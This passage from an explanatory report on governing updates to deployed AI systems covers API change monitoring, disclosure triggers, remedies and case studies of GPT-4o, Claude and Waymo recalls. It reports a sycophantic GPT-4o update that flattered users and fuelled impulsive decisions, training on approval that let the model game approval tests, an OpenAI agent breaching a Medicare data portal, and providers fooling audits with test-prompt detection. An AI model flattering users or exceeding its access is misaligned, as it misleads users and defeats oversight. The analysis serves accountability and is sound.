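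An earlier study from the same group, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025), gives a better idea of how common changes are. It used the probabilities that some APIs report for each possible next token. These contain so much information that hourly checks cost 14 cents a year, but only 23% of the reachable endpoints reported them. The study monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. By its counts, an open-weight model changed about once per year of monitoring and a closed model about once in four years, though the second figure rests on just three changes, none of them in OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Customers might expect the reverse, because an open-weight model's published weights never need to change, but the host can still change everything around them.

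A signal from any of these methods, like a drift alarm, shows only that something changed, so the hospital would still have to rerun its own tests on discharge letters. The controlled experiments also did not test rewritten system prompts or new filters, so their detection rates may not apply to those changes.

A provider that wanted to hide a change could recognise the test prompts and answer them with the old model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes using prompts that look like ordinary traffic and comparing the API's answers with those of a reference copy that the tester runs. This can show whether a host serves the model it advertises, not just whether the model has changed. But the tester needs full access to the reference model, which rules out most closed models.

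### Three triggers for disclosure

To replace vague wording about "material" changes, Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers, each with its own duty.

| Trigger | Condition | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Test scores or refusals shift by more than a set amount, or a dangerous ability appears | Full re-evaluation |
| Drift | Answers to a large set of fixed prompts shift by more than a set amount | Update the documentation |
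| Component | The provider changes the system prompt, filters, retrieval, routing, tools, computing budget or tokenizer (the part that splits text into tokens) | Log and disclose the change within a fixed period |

A real change to a system prompt is a good test of the proposal. On 16 April 2026 Anthropic added a line to Claude Code, its programming assistant, that limited final answers to 100 words unless the task required more. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. While investigating complaints about quality, the company ran broader tests, removing lines from the prompt to see the effect of each. One test showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

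The capability trigger would probably have missed this change. A 5% threshold would have been too high, and a 2% threshold would have worked only if the company had run the broader tests before release. The drift trigger would probably have fired, since a word limit visibly changes the answers, but only for someone monitoring Claude Code itself, because the new line was not present when the same model was used through the API.

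The component trigger would have applied on 16 April regardless of the test results. It is the most dependable of the three for this kind of change, but it gives customers the least information, because they can't tell from a log entry about a new line in the prompt that the quality of the code has dropped. The reporting period also matters, because if companies had 30 days to disclose, Anthropic could have added the line and removed it before publishing anything.

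A second fault in Claude Code would have been harder for any of the triggers to catch. In March Anthropic made a change meant to clear the model's old reasoning once, after a user had been away for an hour. A bug caused the reasoning to be cleared at every turn after that, which made the model forgetful. Even in a careful log, the engineers would have described the change they intended rather than the bug. A drift monitor that sends short, fresh prompts would also have missed it, because it would never have left a session idle for an hour.

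Abraham and Bucknall describe their thresholds as illustrative and leave open how to set them. Companies could also tune their models to a known set of test prompts, as with any fixed threshold. The proposal fits open-weight models less well, because people who download a model can alter it without telling its developer. A rule could still cover commercial hosts, which control what they serve and account for most of the suspected changes in the 2025 monitoring study.

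Contracts are another obstacle. Six of the nine providers restrict benchmarking. Cohere does so explicitly, although it has the second-highest disclosure score. The other five have broader clauses against competing products that could cover benchmarking. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under such a clause, and press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. An outside tester who detects a silent update may therefore have broken the terms of service by testing. Abraham and Bucknall recommend a legal safe harbour for good-faith testing by auditors and researchers, perhaps on condition that they publish their methods and notify the provider.

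### Why providers don't announce every change

Chauvin and colleagues asked four companies about suspected changes in 2025. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

Some of the reasons for this are legitimate. A large host changes its hardware and software constantly, and most of these changes make no difference to customers. In December 2025, for example, the monitor built by Leshin and colleagues signalled a change at the host Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. Few customers would want a notice every time a machine fails. Too much detail about a new safety filter could also help attackers, as with register entries. Other reasons mainly serve the provider. Abraham and Bucknall expect companies to resist fixed triggers because they raise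 costs, expose the companies to audits and limit their freedom to adjust a model quietly.

Keeping old snapshots available also costs money, so providers retire them. In 2023 OpenAI maintained its snapshots for only a few months, which Narayanan and Kapoor complained about. A hospital that selects a fixed snapshot will therefore still have to switch eventually, but it can test the replacement before the provider retires the old version.

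The respectable reasons for withholding details justify short notices more than silence. A notice such as "Safety filter changed, 3 June" gives an attacker almost no useful information, but it is enough for the hospital to rerun its test letters that afternoon. Hosts could record routine hardware changes in a machine-readable log, so that a customer whose monitor signals a change at 2 a.m. can look up what happened then.

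## What happens when a revision is needed

When a trigger is met or staff confirm a fault, someone has to choose what to do. A stronger action stops more of the harm but also removes more of the system's benefits. The table lists seven actions for the invented hospital alarm, from mildest to most severe.

| Action | When it fits | Example | What it can break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn users | They can recognise the condition and do something else instead | Tell nurses not to trust low scores after dialysis | Warnings pile up until nobody reads them |
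| Narrow the permitted use | Software or staff can detect the conditions that cause the failure | Withhold scores for dialysis patients | Those patients lose an alarm that caught 62% of deteriorations |
| Patch a component | The cause is known and lies outside the model | Repair the laboratory feed | Another part may have relied on the old behaviour |
| Roll back | The fault arrived with a recent update | Return from version 2.2 to 2.1 | Faults that 2.2 fixed come back |
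| Retrain | The model itself is at fault and better data exist | Add records of dialysis patients | Scores change for every patient |
| Suspend | The possible harm is severe, or nobody knows the cause | Stop all messages during the investigation | Nurses have got out of the habit of checking without it |
| Retire | No likely repair would make it better than the alternative | Remove the alarm for good | Anything built on its scores stops working |

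Staff seldom take these actions in order of severity. Retraining takes months, so a hospital that found a serious fault in its alarm would usually warn nurses and narrow the alarm's use the same day, then start the repair. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, handled a flooding problem this way, according to the *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) it filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected flood water that it couldn't safely cross. It slowed down but kept going. The same day, Waymo excluded fast roads from its cars' operational design domain at times and places with a high risk of flooding. It decided on a recall four days later and was still developing the permanent fix in May.

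Suspension removes the whole service, so a fault that staff can contain is not reason enough for it. Regulators can also impose it. A paper from the California State Assembly notes that Cruise, another driverless taxi company, lost both its permit to carry the public and its permit to test without a human operator.

### Re-running the old failures

A regression test checks that a change hasn't broken something that used to work or brought back an old fault. Suppose the alarm caught 31 of 50 dialysis patients and missed 19, and the provider retrains it for this group. The new version catches nine of the 19 but misses ten of the 31, so it catches 30 in total, one fewer than before. A test on only the 19 would not reveal this decline. The provider therefore has to test the new version on both the patients the old one caught and those it missed, and keep both groups out of the training data.

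The tests also have to cover features that nobody meant to change. Waymo's software includes a feature that keeps its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. The software then wrongly classified some cars that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and they drove on while its red lights were still flashing. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the older feature had not caused this behaviour before the release. A standing set of school bus scenarios would have been more likely to catch the problem than a test of the new predictions alone.

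Waymo installed a fix between 5 and 17 November. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, counted five more violations that month, after Waymo said it had updated the software. Some of those cars may not yet have received the fix. But Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry a year later into whether the fix had failed, and that most of the violations occurred after Waymo said it was in place. A register entry should therefore stay open after a repair until monitoring shows that the failure has stopped in real use.

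### Rollbacks and staged releases

Rolling back is often the fastest repair because the old version already exists and has a record, including of its faults. If version 2.2 of the alarm fixed the dialysis problem but rings too often at night, returning to 2.1 will reduce the night-time alarms but bring back the dialysis problem. The hospital has to reopen ALARM-007 and restart the four-hourly observations on the same day. It also has to restore the cut-off used with 2.1, since the one tuned for 2.2 may not suit the older version's scores.

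A rollback can also fail. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Capability Evolution*, simulated six rounds of upgrades to a robot's skills. When behaviour drifted after an upgrade, rolling back worked in 79.8% of cases. Results from a simulated robot arm may not apply to a hospital, but failure in about one in five cases is a good reason to rehearse a rollback before one is needed.

The same experiment tested staged release, in which a new version must pass several checks before it takes over. In one check, shadow operation, the new version runs alongside the old one but nobody acts on its output. Shadow operation revealed 40% of the upgrade faults that isolated tests missed. Installing every upgrade immediately gave a higher task success rate (72.9% against 67.4%), but by the last round 60% of those activations were unsafe, compared with none under staged release.

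After shadow operation, a provider can release the new version to a few users first. This limits harm, though less than people might expect. Suppose four hospitals of equal size have 100 deteriorations a month between them, and an update cuts an alarm's sensitivity from 80% to 70%. If it takes 100 deteriorations to detect the drop, the alarm will miss ten extra patients by then, whether the update runs at all four hospitals for one month or at one hospital for four months. Staging reduces the harm after detection. If staff need two weeks to investigate and roll back, the faulty version misses about five more patients at four hospitals but only about one at a single hospital. Staging helps most with faults that quickly become obvious, such as a broken feed, and least with a slight loss of accuracy.

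### Who needs to know, and which documents change

Suppose the hospital decides to withhold scores for dialysis patients. The nurses on the next shift have to know before they start, or they may mistake a missing score for a good one. The provider has to know so that it can warn other hospitals. Patients who were harmed, or their families, should hear about it, and the law may require a report to a regulator.

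The hospital updates the status, workaround and date in the register entry. If the provider applies the restriction everywhere, it also revises the model card and the instructions for use. A fault in the training data belongs in the datasheet, and the failed cases belong in the regression tests.

People may forget to revise the trigger. Suppose dialysis patients account for 10% of deteriorations, and the alarm catches 62% of theirs and 82% of everyone else's, or 80% overall. Once the hospital excludes dialysis patients, measured sensitivity rises to 82%, although the alarm is no better for anyone. If the threshold stays the same, sensitivity can fall by two more points before anyone has to act.

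Waymo's recalls show that a duty to inform can miss people the recall affects. American rules require manufacturers to notify the owners of recalled vehicles, but Waymo owns all its cars, so it concludes in its reports that it has nobody to notify. Passengers and road workers have to learn of a recall from the published report or the news.

Telling people late can do its own damage, even if the company has already stopped the original harm. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, but the government didn't learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Until it knew about the breach, the government couldn't check its own systems or decide whom to warn. A trigger should have one deadline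 for telling the people affected and a later one for explaining the cause, so that a slow investigation doesn't delay the warning.

### OpenAI withdraws a flattering model

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use and feedback that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the damage, and on Monday it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

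OpenAI published two explanations. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which VentureBeat (2025) dates to 29 April, attributes the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) followed three days later and reveals much more. Before the release, some expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the standard tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI released the update rather than hold it back on the testers' impressions alone, and now describes that as the wrong call. It does not name the people who made the decision.

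The favourable numbers were weaker evidence than they looked. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals used to train the model, and the trial with users also used such ratings. A model trained to win approval will tend to do well in a test of approval, even if it does so by flattering users. The testers had noticed something that this kind of test couldn't measure, although they were more worried about tone and style than about sycophancy.

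OpenAI had also tested many of the changes separately. It believes that each looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This is a strong reason to run regression tests on the combined version.

OpenAI's staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the Model Spec, OpenAI's statement of how its models should behave, had a whole section against it. But no release test measured sycophancy, so violating that principle could not block a release. The earlier discussions suggest that the version OpenAI restored had some of the same weakness, so the rollback alone would not have justified closing a register entry on sycophancy.

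In hindsight, OpenAI would have been helped by a rule such as "if two expert testers report odd behaviour, the release waits until someone has built a test for it". But OpenAI doesn't report how often testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine, so nobody outside the company can tell how many good releases this rule would have delayed. A slower release might not have been enough either, because OpenAI had already tried the model on a small group and misread the result.

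OpenAI said afterwards that behaviour problems could block a release even when the metrics looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests and sometimes let volunteers try a version early. It had not announced the April update, which it expected to be subtle, but promised to announce even small updates in future and list their known limitations.

### Claude gets worse, twice

The faults that degraded Anthropic's Claude in August 2025 were in the software that ran the models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, gives the timeline.

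| Fault | Began | Fixed or rolled back | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August | From 4 September | 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Corrupted output | 25 August | 2 September | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers; obvious errors in code |
| Faulty choice of the next token | Late August | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 | The likeliest token sometimes dropped out |

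Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not tell their reports from the usual variation in feedback, and it opened an investigation only late in the month. Its evaluations did not detect the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy controls also limited how much engineers could read of the conversations that had gone wrong. On 29 August, a routine change to how staff spread requests across servers made the routing fault much worse. Complaints jumped that day, but staff did not immediately connect them with the change.

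A hypothetical example shows why the average failure rate was a poor guide. Suppose Claude normally gets 10% of test questions wrong but gets 30% wrong on the unsuitable servers. If 0.8% of requests go to those servers, the overall failure rate rises from 10% to 10.16%, and engineers would need several hundred thousand graded answers to detect the difference reliably. Even if 16% of requests go there, the overall rate is only 13.2%. But if engineers sent 200 test questions to each group of servers, they could easily detect the difference between 30% and 10%. In hindsight, a trigger based on the gap between server groups could have been met within days, while one based on the number of complaints might not have been met before 29 August.

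The token fault came from an attempted repair. In December 2024 engineers found that the most probable token occasionally went missing, and they added a workaround. In August they rewrote the code to fix what they took to be the root cause and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a deeper bug. Re-running the December case once might not have exposed this bug, because it appeared only under certain conditions, and the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Regression tests for such software have to re-run each old failure case many times under different loads. Anthropic could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the change there too, which is a sensible precaution when the old code is available and restoring it does little harm.

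Anthropic posted notices on its public status page while it worked on the problem. In *Model output quality* (2025), it told users on 12 September that it had found the root causes, and five days later linked to the full account. It also promised to run more sensitive evaluations continuously on the systems that customers use.

Seven months later Anthropic had to explain another decline, in Claude Code. Besides the word limit and the bug that repeatedly cleared the model's reasoning, one cause was deliberate: on 4 March 2026 the company lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium because users were complaining of long waits. Its own tests had shown only a slight loss of intelligence. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic tried to make the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default. Anthropic restored the old default on 7 April.

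Anthropic's evaluations again did not at first reproduce the problems users described. Staff often used different builds from the public one, and two unrelated internal experiments made the reasoning bug harder to reproduce. In an outside audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files, Stella Laurenzo found that the assistant had shifted from researching a problem first to editing the code first (InfoQ, 2026). Anthropic's account doesn't confirm every claim in the audit, but the symptoms match closely.

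The changes Anthropic promised in 2025 had evidently not solved the problem of detection. But those changes were aimed at the servers, while the 2026 faults were in the product built on top of them and did not affect the API. This time Anthropic promised to put more staff on the public build and to test every change to Claude Code's system prompt broadly. It also promised to gradually release any change that might reduce intelligence, with "soak periods" in which the change stays at one stage long enough for problems to appear.

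### Waymo loses the freeway and keeps the city

The Waymo case has the clearest record of who decided what. The company described the spring events in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The autumn incident counts come from Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six events in Phoenix, cars drive past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones |
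| From 20 April | Waymo's Field Safety Committee reviews the events and restricts freeway driving until it has better ways of handling closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 19 May | The committee restricts freeway driving again |
| 8 June | Waymo's Safety Board decides to recall the software in 3,871 vehicles |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo installs a fix; freeway driving starts to resume on 25 June |
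| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes |
| 9 November | Three more, in a construction closure near Burlingame, California |
| 10 November | A car tries to get past police who are slowing freeway traffic |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
| By 17 November | Waymo halts freeway rides across the country |
| 19 November | Waymo files two recalls, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles |

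In the spring, Waymo divided the work sensibly. The Field Safety Committee could take the cars off the freeway within a day, and the Safety Board could then spend three weeks deciding on a recall while the danger was contained. Waymo was slower to give the public details. A Bay Area passenger had posted a video of a Waymo behaving strangely in a construction zone, but the statement SFist (2026) quotes mentioned only "recent technical learnings". The seven cars appeared in the recall report a month later.

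Waymo filed the first version of the report with NHTSA on 17 June, describing the remedy in general terms and promising an update. In the amended version of 2 July, it explained that the cars would recognise construction zones better, give them more priority over other freeway hazards and slow down when they might be inside one. The amended version contained no test results to show how well the fix worked.

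By October, Waymo's cars were entering closed lanes again. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) treated this as a recurrence. It told KQED that the incidents had followed "prior restrictions and corrective actions" and that freeway driving posed an imminent hazard to public safety (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). The freeway restriction lasts until Waymo shows the department that it has taken effective corrective action. It covers both of Waymo's driverless permits, for public service and for testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026).

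The order withdrew one operating condition, freeway driving, and left the rest of the service unchanged. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, reports that only five of Waymo's 13 operating areas had freeway service, and the cars could still use ordinary streets. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, points out that Waymo stopped freeway rides in every market although the order covered only California. That was the right scope, because a software fault isn't limited to one state.

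One of the November recalls concerns closed freeway lanes. Waymo reports no related collisions or injuries and was still working on a fix at the end of the month. The other recall followed a collision. The car had obeyed a police officer directing traffic, but then something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo finished installing a fix for this problem on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

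By taking Waymo's cars off the freeway, the DMV could remove the risk they pose to workers standing behind a row of cones there, without giving up the cars' benefit on city streets. Waymo could object that its cars have a good record overall, since it says they are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. If that figure is right, the restriction may make some passengers less safe by putting them into cars driven by people. But the figure is an average over all driving, so it is weak evidence about the risk to those workers.

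### Would better triggers have acted sooner?

| | GPT-4o | Claude, 2025 | Waymo, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the company already recorded the limitation? | As behaviour to avoid, with no release test | The missing token, yes; the other faults were new | Yes, in the June recall |
| Was there a trigger? | None that covered sycophancy | None published | No published threshold; the DMV could restrict a permit |
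| What led to action? | User feedback and internal signals | Persistent complaints | The DMV's order |
| Time from the start to containment | About five days | About a month for the routing fault | Up to six weeks in California |
| What might have worked, with hindsight? | Hold the release when testers are uneasy | Compare groups of servers | Restrict freeway driving at the first recurrence |

The last suggestion is the strongest because Waymo could have written it in June, without knowing what would happen in October. The company had just fixed a known failure, so one more car in a closed lane would have been direct evidence that the fix was incomplete. If Waymo had suspended freeway driving after the first autumn incident, it might have prevented up to ten others. The rule's drawback is that a single incident might have had an unusual cause, and Waymo has not published how many construction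 zones its cars passed correctly. A milder version would require a review within a day of the first incident and a restriction after the second.

The rules for GPT-4o and Claude rely more on hindsight. Someone writing triggers for Claude in July 2025 would have had little reason to pick a mismatch between groups of servers out of the hundreds of things that could go wrong. It would have been easier to think of a general duty to investigate when users keep reporting something that the tests don't show. In all four episodes, involving the two companies' products and the freeway, people outside the test team noticed signs of trouble that checking the metrics had not prevented.

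These cases are also a biased sample, because they became public when something went badly enough to need an explanation. A case where a trigger stopped a faulty update early may never appear in a company's blog or a recall report.
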